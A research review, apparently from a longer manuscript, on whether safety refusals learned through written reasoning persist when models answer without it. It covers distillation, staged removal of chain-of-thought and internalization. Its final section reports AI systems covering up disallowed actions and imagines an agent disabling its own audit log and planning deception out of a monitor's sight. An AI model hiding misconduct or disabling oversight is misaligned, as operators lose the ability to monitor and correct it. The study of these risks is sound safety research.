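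Removing the traces from the refusals also lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on mathematics and science problems. The model scored 74.5% before this training, 77.2% after training with traces, and 57.8% after training without them. It also gave more harmful responses when trained without traces than with them. *ThinkSafe* suggests that switching between thinking for harmless prompts and not thinking for harmful ones destabilizes the model's reasoning, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

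This kind of mixed training also forces the model to choose whether to think before it has written anything about the request. If it fails to recognize a harmful request then, it starts a trace, and every trace in its training data led to a helpful answer. That could explain why the refusals gave so little protection. A student trained entirely on direct answers would not face this choice, so the result is weaker evidence against answer distillation than it appears.

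Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, ran a cruder version of the test. They trained four reasoning models to respond to harmful prompts with an empty thinking block and one fixed sentence of refusal. Other copies learned from refusals with traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under a carefully designed prompt. Each set had 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The researchers then tested the models on 50 harmful questions, once in plain form and once under each of two attacks that reword them. These are the average attack success rates:

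| Model | No added training | Empty thinking block | Improved traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 63.3% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 34.7% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

Reasoning traces worked far better than an empty thinking block in all three DeepSeek students, but Qwen3-14B was safest with the empty block. The difference is probably due to Qwen3's thinking switch, for which Alibaba had already trained the model to answer after an empty thinking block. DeepSeek's students had instead learned to imitate a model that reasons. With the direct refusals, however, Qwen3-14B's score on a programming benchmark fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

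Short reasoning traces written by GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, were enough to lower the average attack success rate to between 1.3% and 12.7%. A student's safety examples therefore seem to need some written reasoning, but not the long deliberation typical of reasoning models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its student

*When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety*, the study of 18 models, also compares DeepSeek-R1 with a 32-billion-parameter student trained to reproduce R1's reasoning traces. Both models reason before they answer.

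| | DeepSeek-R1 | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 65% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8% | 8% |
| Safety calibration | 77 | 57 |

The student wrote longer traces than its teacher, averaging 4,729 characters to the teacher's 3,533, but refused far fewer harmful requests. With 100 harmful prompts, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is probably real. The gap in calibration is less certain because R1's score of 77 comes from a single run, and its average over three runs was 71. The student is 14 points below that average, which is about the smallest difference the study can reliably detect.

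The manuscript attributes the gap to reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes a stage of R1's reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless responses, using a reward model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. The students only imitated about 800,000 samples of R1's output, which on this view taught them the form of its reasoning but not its judgment.

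But the two models differ in other ways that could produce the same gap. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the student, and DeepSeek built the student on a Qwen model instead of one of its own. The manuscript acknowledges the difference in size and cites DeepSeek V3, an ordinary chat model as large as R1 that scored only 55. V3's score shows that size alone doesn't produce good calibration, but a reasoning model a twentieth the size of R1 might still be less well calibrated because it is smaller.

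Results for R1's other students suggest that size and starting model matter a good deal. *STAR-1* measured the share of safe responses to harmful prompts in several of them:

| Student of DeepSeek-R1 | Safe responses | After STAR-1 training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen, 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama, 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% |

The 14-billion-parameter student reached 64.5% before the extra training. All four students learned from the same teacher without reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't explain the 29-point gap between the smallest and largest students.

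The last column challenges the manuscript's explanation more directly. STAR-1 training also has students imitate R1, using 1,000 traces that R1 wrote with a safety policy in view, and it made the students much safer. Zhang and colleagues found the same in the 32-billion-parameter student. Its average attack success rate fell from 52.0% to 31.3% after training on safe responses that R1 had written under its default prompt, and to 3.3% with the improved traces, while over-refusal rose from 2.0% to 7.3%. The manuscript cites this study as evidence that imitating R1's traces doesn't transfer safety, but that conclusion applies only to the default traces.

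The default traces failed largely because of a flaw that Zhang and colleagues call weak vacillation, in which R1 rejects the harmful request but hesitates over a harmless-looking part of the prompt, such as an instruction to play a character. Filtering the data for safety doubled the share of traces with this flaw from 33% to 66%, because the filter removed other kinds of bad traces but missed these. Removing every other risky pattern from the data did not make the 7-billion-parameter student safer, but removing weak vacillation as well reduced its attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

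Reinforcement learning wasn't clearly better than imitation in the one direct comparison, either. In *ThinkSafe*, reinforcement learning with a safety reward lowered Qwen3-0.6B's safety average from 48.2% to 37.0%, while fine-tuning on the model's own traces lowered it to 29.7% in about a seventh of the time. A model this small may not be representative. Still, R1's students probably needed good safety examples more than they needed reinforcement learning. A fair test would train two copies of a student on the same safety data, one through imitation and the other through reinforcement learning.

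Students can also pick up a teacher's arbitrary habits of wording. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that certain opening sentences determined whether one of R1's students refused. Those sentences had much the same effect on a second student built from a different base model, so both may have inherited the link between wording and refusal from R1.

### What students keep from before

A student also starts with behavior learned in its earlier training. Pathmanathan and Huang studied this with seven reasoning models as teachers and six chat models, of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as students. They used deliberative alignment, except that each student learned from a teacher's reasoning traces instead of its own.

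Larger teachers gave safer responses to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. A weak teacher lowered a student's general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its performance when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students learned to reason about safety, and often did so even in responses that turned out unsafe. Their failures were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe response from a student got a safe one more than half the time.

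Pathmanathan and Huang suspected that the unsafe responses came from habits that the student had before distillation. To test this, they compared each student with its base model, meaning the same chat model before it learned from the teacher. Both models read the same prompt and response. At every position, each assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities P have moved from the base model's probabilities Q:

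D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over every possible next token v

It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tokens are possible, "Sorry" and "Sure", and the base model gives each a probability of 50%. If the student gives "Sorry" 90%, the divergence is 0.37. If the student gives it 55%, the divergence is only 0.005. Averaging over all L tokens of the prompt and response gives one number for the whole text:

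average KL divergence = (1/L) × Σ D(P at position l ‖ Q at position l), summed over l = 1 to L

Unsafe responses had a lower average divergence than safe ones, so the student stayed closer to its original behavior on those texts. The published distributions come from the smallest student, and those for safe and unsafe responses overlap.

One weakness of this evidence is that any long, helpful text might have a low divergence, because distillation put little pressure on the student to change how it writes ordinary instructions. A harmful answer could then resemble the base model's writing even if something else caused the student to comply. The researchers' results partly support this concern, since the measure evidently penalizes good answers too. When they sampled eight responses and kept the one with the highest divergence, attack success rates fell by 17% to 32%, but performance on grade-school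 mathematics also fell by 30%.

The researchers got better results with a second measure, which compared the two models' internal activations at the final token and kept the response with the least similar activations. Attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, and the mathematics score fell by 8%. The method also lowered attack success rates by 22% to 48% in students that had gone through reinforcement learning, which means reinforcement learning had not removed their old behavior. The method hardly helped models with ordinary instruction training, so Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that this uncertainty is a side effect of teaching a model to reason.

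In all these tests, the students could write reasoning traces. With reasoning off, a student would probably behave even more like its base model, since every safety example it learned from began with a trace. It could still be safe, because the base models were chat models that already had some safety training. In *STAR-1*'s tests, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 81% of harmful prompts. A student that refuses a plain harmful request without reasoning may therefore have learned to do so before it was trained on the teacher's traces.

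## Training a model to reason without writing the steps

In internalization, a developer first teaches a model to write its reasoning steps, then removes the steps and keeps training until the model answers correctly without them. OpenAI's recipe for deliberative alignment doesn't require a model to reach its decision without a written trace. When an operator turns that model's reasoning off, it has to answer with weights that were trained for answering after reasoning.

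Researchers developed the technique on arithmetic, where each step has one correct value, and have only recently applied it to safety. The arithmetic research is still useful here because it shows which kinds of reasoning a network can learn to do internally and what it loses in the process.

### How much a network can compute before its first word

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, processes text through a stack of layers, each of which can use results only from the layers below it. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model used in several of these experiments, has 12 layers, so one forward pass allows at most 12 layers of work in a row. Writing a token gets around this limit because the top layer's result becomes text that the bottom layer takes as input in the next pass. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes each generated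 token as another pass through all the layers. With a trace of 46 tokens, the typical length for a four-digit multiplication in the experiments below, GPT-2 Small gets 47 passes, or 564 layers in sequence, before it begins its answer, compared with 12 layers if it answers directly.

The limit applies only to steps that depend on the results of earlier steps. Adding 16 numbers one at a time takes 15 steps, but a network that adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, needs only four rounds. A long trace therefore doesn't prove that the problem needs a deep computation.

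There is a mathematical proof that the bottleneck is real. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) starts from a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which guarantees that a model with L layers fails at certain tasks of L dependent steps whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens), d is the size of the model's vectors, p is the numerical precision and n is the length of the input. Suppose a two-layer model has a product of 50,000 on the left. The exponent on the right is 1/256, so the guarantee applies only once n reaches 50,000^256, a number with about 1,200 digits. No prompt is that long, so the theorem establishes that a limit exists but not where a real model would reach it.

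Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a more practical measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, mainly to help judge how much reasoning a model could keep out of its trace. These bounds describe what a model's design allows, but the trained model may use much less.

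Other designs allow more reasoning without written steps. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that such a network has the capacity to carry out a substantial part of a reasoning trace internally. But next-token prediction doesn't directly train those hidden steps, so the network may not learn them from pretraining alone.

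Deciding whether to refuse probably doesn't take many sequential steps. In OpenAI's ROT13 example, the model has to decode the letters, work out what the user wants, find the rule that applies and decide. It can decode all the letters at the same time, so there are perhaps four stages, each depending on the one before. Each stage might take several layers, which could well fit into a modern network with dozens of layers. If such a model fails to refuse when it answers without a reasoning trace, a likely reason is that nobody trained its layers to carry out these stages.

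### Copying a teacher's hidden states

In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do in its layers the reasoning that another network, the teacher, wrote out as text. As the teacher writes its steps, each layer produces a vector of activations at each token, which gives a grid of layers by tokens.

1. The researchers take the diagonal of this grid: the first layer's vector at the start of the trace, the second layer's a little later, and so on up to the last layer near the end. A student network receives these vectors in place of its own and learns to produce the answer from them.
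2. Another network, the emulator, sees only the problem and learns to predict the vectors, one per layer.
3. The researchers connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on final answers, with no further reference to the teacher's steps.

The diagonal pairs early steps with low layers and late steps with high ones, so the emulator can work through the problem layer by layer. On four-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small reached 100% validation accuracy with the diagonal and 29.9% with only the vectors from the first token of the trace. That token is a separator, so its vectors contain none of the written steps. A model trained without any trace did about as well (29% on the test set).

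Word problems were harder, partly because a teacher can write the same solution in more than one order, such as 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that predicts the average of the two resulting sets of vectors matches neither. Letting the emulator choose among several candidates raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%. This problem would be much worse for safety reasoning, since a model can justify the same refusal in many ways.

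The last step raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a larger version, from 9.4% to 21.9% on word problems. Before this step, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into words that resembled the teacher's steps. Afterwards they could not, so the network had apparently moved away from the teacher's method as it improved.

### Removing the trace a few tokens at a time

A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* that needed no emulator or separate teacher. They trained one model to write the whole trace, then deleted tokens from the start of the trace as training continued.

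The paper's example is 12 × 34. The model reads and writes numbers with the last digit first, which makes carrying easier, so the problem becomes "2 1 × 4 3". The trace contains the two partial products, 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, written as "8 4 + 0 6 3". The answer, 408, is written as "8 0 4".

| Stage | Trace the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
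| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (nothing) | 8 0 4 |

At stage 3, the model no longer writes any part of 48, but it still needs that number for the final sum, so it has to compute it internally. By stage 6, it has to do the same with 360. Each stage requires only slightly more hidden work than the one before.

If the trace is z₁ to z_m, the problem is x and the answer is y, the model at training step t minimizes

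−log P(y, z_(s+1), …, z_m | x), where s = ⌊Δ × t / T⌋

until s reaches m and no trace is left. T is the number of training steps in an epoch (one pass through the training data), and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch. For multiplication, the researchers set Δ to 8. With 808,000 training problems in batches of 32, the model had about 3,200 updates to adjust to each lost token.

Training was unstable even at this pace, and the researchers used several remedies:

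- **Resetting the optimizer.** The optimizer, which turns errors into weight changes, keeps running estimates of how large recent gradients were. Deleting a token makes those estimates wrong, so the researchers cleared them each time.
- **Removal smoothing.** They occasionally deleted extra tokens, with the probability of o extra tokens proportional to e^(−4o). This gives no extra deletion 98% of the time, but the rare exceptions prepare the model for the next stage.
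- **Deleting from the start.** Deleting from the end worked much worse. The researchers suspect that the model can spread early steps across its processing of the whole problem, whereas late steps depend on earlier ones and leave few positions in which to compute them.

In tests on seven-digit multiplication, accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed any one of these or doubled the pace to 16 tokens per epoch. Even with the full method, one nine-digit run solved the task and another failed, though the two differed only in their random seed.

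The table compares both methods with models trained on answers alone and models that wrote a full trace. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

| Model and task | No trace | Copied hidden states | Staged removal | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4 × 4 digits | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 × 5 digits | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
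| GPT-2 Small, 9 × 9 digits | 0% | – | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium, GSM8K | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | – | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | – | 51% | 68% |

Staged removal almost closed the gap between no trace and a full trace on multiplication, where every problem follows the same procedure. On word problems, it recovered 17 of the 28 points in GPT-2 Small, 13 of 30 in Mistral 7B, and only 3 of 46 in Phi-3. These models are old and small, and the word-problem traces were short, with a median of 24 tokens on the test set. A safety trace can run to hundreds of tokens. Removing a 1,000-token trace at 8 tokens per epoch would take 125 epochs.

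A developer can also train a model to skip only some of the written steps. GPT-2 Small never managed 11-digit multiplication without writing any steps, but with some of them removed it was still right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as when it wrote them all. This differs from running a model at low reasoning effort because the network has been trained to make up for the missing text.

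### Which kinds of reasoning a model can absorb

A developer might also skip the stages and train a model directly on the answers it reaches with extra text. This is answer distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried it at Meta in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. The title borrows from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. The researchers ran Llama-2-70B-chat with four methods that produce intermediate text, kept the consistent answers, discarded the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the same model on those answers.

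The methods differ in what the model writes before its final answer. In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question. In System 2 Attention, it rewrites the prompt to leave out biased or irrelevant material. In Branch-Solve-Merge, which is used to judge the quality of other models' answers, it lists criteria, scores an answer on each one separately and combines the scores. In chain of thought, it works through a problem step by step.

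| Method and task | Direct, before | With intermediate text | Direct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention, questions with a biased hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
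| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The first three methods carried over to direct answers almost completely, and in three of their four tasks the trained model outperformed the method it learned from. Part of this is explained by filtering, because the model trained on answers that recurred across many attempts, and part by practice at the task. On the last-letter task, training the model on its own filtered direct answers raised accuracy to 69.5% without intermediate text at any stage.

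Yu and colleagues found that chain of thought on mathematics didn't carry over at all when they trained on only 7,461 examples and removed all the steps at once. But Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, reached 51% on the same benchmark with about 378,000 examples and staged removal of the steps, so a network can learn to solve some of these problems directly. The larger dataset accounts for much of the difference, since Mistral scored 38% after training on it with no written steps at all.

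Safety judgments are similar in some ways to the methods that worked. Ignoring a biased hint is similar to ignoring the role-play or flattery in a jailbreak, and scoring an answer against separate criteria is similar to checking a request against separate rules. A network can do much of this in parallel. By this analogy, a model should be able to learn to do the reasoning behind most refusals without writing it out, but have more trouble with requests whose harm emerges only through a chain of inferences. This is a guess, because none of the five tasks measured refusals.

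### Doubts about what happens inside

A model that answers correctly without writing out its reasoning may not be working through the steps internally. Yijiong Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, tested this with chains of simple additions and subtractions, such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, ending with a question about A. Every value lay between 0 and 19. Yu trained probes to read each intermediate value from each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt.

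One of the two models was a version of Mistral 7B trained with staged removal on GSM8K. The probes found its intermediate values in order, each a few layers after the one before. On longer problems, the later steps moved to higher layers until the 32 layers ran out. Accuracy fell from 78.2% with three steps to 31.9% with four and 4.8% with five, which is no better than guessing one of 20 values.

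The other model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had no such training, and Yu told it to answer immediately. It got 65.2% of the five-step problems right, but while the probes could detect the starting value and the answer, they could detect hardly any of the values in between. Yu concludes that the model relied on experience instead of calculating.

Both models did much worse when the same equations were listed in reverse order. Mistral's accuracy on three-step problems fell from 78.2% to 13.7%, and Qwen's on five-step problems fell from 65.2% to 14.9%. Other models that wrote out their steps stayed close to 100% in either order. The order probably matters because a network processes text from left to right, so it can compute as it goes if the known value comes first, but can't start until the end of the prompt if that value comes last. A model that has to answer immediately might have the same difficulty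 with a harmful request whose revealing detail comes last.

Later research answers some of these doubts. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of a model that had learned four-digit multiplication through staged removal of the written steps. The model had only two layers of four attention heads each, and it got every test problem right. The same architecture trained directly on answers stayed below 1% accuracy, as did a 12-layer network.

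The two-layer network computes many products at once. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and the network stores information about their product at that position in the text. For each digit of the answer, the second layer looks up the positions that hold the products it needs. For the hundreds digit, those are the products of digit pairs whose place values multiply to 100, plus any carry from the lower digits.

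Yu's probes read only the last token of the prompt, but Bai and colleagues found intermediate results stored at earlier tokens. This weakens Yu's conclusion about Qwen, which may have calculated more than the probes could detect. But the drop in accuracy after reordering doesn't depend on the probes, so that part of the criticism still holds.

The multiplication study also shows that a network can fail to learn a task it is capable of doing. Two layers were enough for the task, but adding ten more didn't help when the model was trained only on answers. That model learned the digits at both ends of the answer but not the ones in the middle, which depend on many distant digits at once. Bai and colleagues fixed this without any written steps by also training the model to predict the running sum from its activations. A poor direct answer is therefore weak evidence that a task needs more layers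 than the network has.

Even Mistral's failure on five-step chains may not reflect a strict limit. When the equations are in order, the answer is 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, which a network could add up in pairs using few layers. Mistral had learned to work one step at a time, which takes more layers than the model has.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea precisely and tests when it succeeds. Let h be a model that produces one token per pass, and let P(h) be the procedure of running h for many steps and keeping only the final answer. A second model h′ from the same class has internalized the procedure if h′(x) = P(h)(x) for every input x and h′ runs faster than P(h). This standard is demanding because a model that matches P(h) only on familiar inputs fails it.

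Their main task was a counter, C₇, that adds each new number to its current state and keeps the remainder after division by 7, so its states run from 0 to 6. If the state is 3 and the next inputs are 5 and 6, the counter goes to 1 and then to 0. The model had to give the final state after 15 to 25 inputs. The researchers trained small transformers on answers alone, on full traces of every state, or with staged removal, and repeated each configuration with 30 random seeds. Runs either worked or performed at chance, so the researchers measured the share of runs that exceeded 95% accuracy.

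Training succeeded on full traces but failed on answers alone. Removing the written steps in stages often succeeded too, even in a network with a single layer. For a fixed number of parameters, wider networks did better than deeper ones. Networks with 25 layers did badly, even though they had a layer for each of the 25 steps. The models evidently learned shortcuts that process many inputs in parallel instead of imitating the written steps one layer at a time.

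The shortcuts were less reliable when the mix of inputs changed. The researchers also tested the models on sequences with the same length and symbols, but sampled so that their totals were skewed. Models that wrote out every state did almost as well as before. Models that had gone through staged removal passed this test much less often, even when they were perfect on ordinary sequences. In the runs the researchers show in detail, accuracy on the skewed sequences fell further with nearly every token removed. They attribute this to a shallow network having to combine many inputs in one operation, which it may learn to do only for the mixtures it saw in training.

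This is the most worrying result for internalizing safety reasoning, because jailbreaks are deliberately unlike the training examples. A model answering without written reasoning could match its reasoned refusals perfectly on a standard benchmark and still fail on an unusual phrasing that it would have handled by writing out the steps. The experiment tested counting in tiny networks, so the size of the effect may be very different for refusals in a large language model.

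Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that staged removal can teach a network parity, a task it could hardly learn from answers alone. A hidden rule selects k positions in a string of d bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. For the string 1011 with the first, third and fourth positions selected, there are three 1s, so the answer is 1. The hidden positions are hard to learn from answers because a partly correct guess gives almost no signal.

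A trace that reports the running parity after each selected bit makes the problem easy, since each step reveals one new position. The researchers analyzed a simplified one-layer network that computes a weighted sum of the bits and checks whether the sum is odd. At each stage, the trace loses its first token, and the network has to add one more selected bit to its hidden sum. After k stages, the sum contains all the selected bits, and the network gives the right answer for every possible string in one pass. This guarantee covers every string partly because the researchers built the odd-or-even check into the network. The models in the counter experiments had to learn such operations themselves, which the researchers think is the main reason those models made mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

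The stages may not be necessary, either. In another experiment, one model was trained on a random mixture of trace lengths, from none to full, with a hint indicating how long the output should be. It learned both to answer directly and to write the full trace. This setup resembles a thinking switch, and the result suggests a developer could teach direct answers without giving up the reasoning mode.

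### From arithmetic to refusals

For safety, internalization would aim to change the weights so that the model's direct answers are like those it would give after writing a safety trace. One place to make this change is in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately after attention has gathered information from other tokens.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that the vector a reaches a feed-forward layer when the model answers directly, and the vector a′ reaches it when a safety trace comes first. The layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. Now define

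ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, so the changed weights produce the same result at this point in the direct answer as the original weights would have produced with the trace. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row, so it can change the output in only one direction. A low-rank change is the sum of a few such products. A rank-8 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 65,536 numbers to describe, instead of about 16.8 million.

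But a ΔW from this formula works for only one vector, so each request would need its own. A developer needs one change that works for all requests, which is possible only if safety traces shift the model's activations in a small number of shared directions. Removing a single direction often disables refusal in ordinary chat models, which is some evidence that they do. The change can still only approximate the trace's effect, because the trace also affects later layers by a path that bypasses the feed-forward layer.

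A test of such a change has to include a comparison with the same model writing its safety reasoning in full, to show how much of the benefit of that reasoning the change keeps. It also has to include harmless requests, because a change that pushes activations in a few shared directions could easily make a model refuse more requests of all kinds.

Even if a low-rank change made a model safer, that wouldn't show that the model had internalized any reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank changes, to train reasoning models on plain refusals with no safety reasoning in the data. The models became safer and kept most of their reasoning ability, and changing only 16 middle layers was often enough. Training without the restriction changed the weights in many more directions than safety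 required. This could explain some of the damage that Zhang and colleagues saw in Qwen3-14B, whose programming score collapsed after it learned to refuse with an empty thinking block.

So a low-rank change can make a model refuse whether or not the change was learned from reasoning traces. To show that reasoning has moved into the weights, an experiment would need to compare two low-rank changes of the same size, one trained to reproduce the effect of safety traces and the other trained only on the refusals. The test should focus on requests where the trace changes the decision, such as harmless questions that sound dangerous and harmful ones in disguise, because both models would probably refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions.

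*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-GUARD, a guard classifier that uses a compromise between written reasoning and none. It adds 32 special tokens after the text it has to classify. It is trained to use 8 of them to represent the case that the text is safe, 8 to represent the case that it is unsafe, and 16 to compare the two. The classifier writes no reasoning before its verdict, although the system can reconstruct a written trace on demand. It can process all the special tokens in the same forward pass. They give the network more places to store intermediate results, like the earlier positions that the multiplication model used, but they don't give it more layers in sequence, because the top layer's output doesn't return to the bottom layer. The design should therefore suit a judgment that weighs two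 interpretations side by side better than one that requires a long chain of inferences.

### Persistence that comes free and persistence that takes training

If a model learns safety only through written reasoning and then behaves safely without it, the behavior has persisted without further training. Internalization instead trains the model to behave that way without written reasoning. An operator may not care about the difference, but it changes what an experiment can show. A high persistence ratio after internalization means that the extra training worked, but it doesn't show how much of the safe behavior would have carried over without that training.

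Measuring the direct answers before and after internalization would separate its effect from that of the earlier safety training. The invented model from the four-cell test refused 60% of harmful requests without reasoning before its safety training and 78% afterwards. If internalization then raised the figure to 92%, 18 of the 32 points gained would have come from the safety training and 14 from internalization. The same distinction applies to the Qwen3Guard developers' work on Qwen3-4B and to the method by Chen and colleagues, since both also trained the direct answers.

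The two kinds of persistence may also fail under different conditions. Free persistence is unplanned, so a developer has to test for it after every change to the safety training. Trained persistence is more dependable on requests like those in the training data, but the counter experiments suggest that it can fail on unfamiliar requests even when written reasoning still works. A developer who trains a model to internalize safety reasoning therefore has good reason to keep the written mode available and to test the direct mode on kinds of attack absent from its training.

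## Covert misconduct in models that do not write out their reasoning

A model engages in covert misconduct when it breaks rules or deceives people and hides it. Claude and other AI systems have already tried to cover up disallowed actions, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives these attempts as one reason for the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team. Researchers have tried reasoning-level training against covert misconduct. Results on refusals are a poor guide to whether the good conduct it teaches would persist without reasoning, because refusal tests measure how a model responds when a user asks for something harmful.

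### Recognizing a covert act

When a request is openly harmful, the words that make it harmful are in the prompt, and a model can detect them as it reads. This helps explain why probes could predict many refusals before the reasoning trace began.

Covert misconduct may occur even when nothing in the request signals harm. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a slow nightly job. After 40 commands, the agent finds that one process takes up most of the time and that a one-line command would turn it off. Engineers use the same command every day, but this process copies the agent's own activity to an audit log. To see the problem, the agent has to consider together what the process does, who relies on it, whether they would agree to lose it, and whether the agent will tell them in its final report. It learned some of these facts at different points in the task, and it has not written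 the report yet.

This is closer to the requests split into fragments, which gpt-oss-120b often pieced together and fulfilled at low reasoning effort, than to a plain request for bomb-making instructions. An agent that writes out no reasoning might likewise turn off the log competently without recognizing that its operator would object. That would arguably be careless rather than deceptive, but the operator would still lose the log.

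Long tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong than a single exchange, where it decides only once whether to refuse. Suppose a long task contains 20 openings for misconduct. An agent with a 99% chance of behaving well at each one has an 18% chance of at least one lapse. If the 99% falls to 97% when the agent doesn't write out its reasoning, the chance of a lapse rises to 46%. These figures are invented and treat the openings as independent, but they show how a slightly higher risk at each decision could make misconduct much more likely over a whole task.

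Some covert acts are much easier to recognize. One test in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a summary of the company's safety evaluations, gives Claude programming tasks whose answers are already available on the computer, for instance in a newer version of the software. Anthropic measures how often Claude uses such an answer without telling the user. Because the rule is simply to say where the solution came from, a model could probably learn to follow it without reasoning, much as it learns to refuse a plainly harmful request.

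### How much a model can plan without writing

Hiding misconduct takes reasoning too. To deceive its operator over a long task, an agent has to work out what the operator can see, choose an action the operator won't notice, and keep its account consistent afterwards. Without a reasoning trace, it has nowhere private to write this down, and the limited depth of a forward pass restricts how many dependent steps it can take internally. Turning reasoning off could therefore make an agent worse at both recognizing misconduct and carrying out sophisticated misconduct.

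How reassuring this is depends on how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. Researchers measure this by having models immediately answer questions that link several facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the inventor of dynamite was born?" *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites experiments by Greenblatt in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of questions that, like this one, link three facts. Its accuracy rose to 34% when 300 tokens of counting came before the answer.

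The counting is unrelated to the question, but it gives the network more positions to compute in, as LR-GUARD's special tokens do. An earlier study replaced the reasoning traces of commercial models with strings of periods and found no benefit. But Greenblatt found that filler text also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although nobody had trained them to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* found that the benefit grows with the length of the filler, levels off, and then shrinks at very long lengths.

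A model that fails two thirds of the time at linking three facts is unlikely to manage a long deception without writing out its reasoning. But these measurements come from models released in 2025, and the ability to reason without writing is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning in its trace. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's trace is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

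The same ability could help a model behave well, because a model that can take more steps internally is more likely to notice that a process it is about to turn off is an audit log. But capacity isn't enough. In the multiplication experiments, a network with more than enough layers failed to learn the task from answers alone. Developers train models heavily to complete tasks. Unless they also train models to consider who would object, even when answering directly, the models may use the extra capacity mostly to complete the task.

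An agent with its reasoning turned off still writes commands, code comments and messages, which become input for later steps. It could work through a plan in that text over many forward passes, so the depth limit constrains a long task much less than it does a single answer. A monitor can read all of this text, so it is a bad place to plan something secret. But some covert misconduct, such as leaving a failed test out of a summary, takes hardly any planning.

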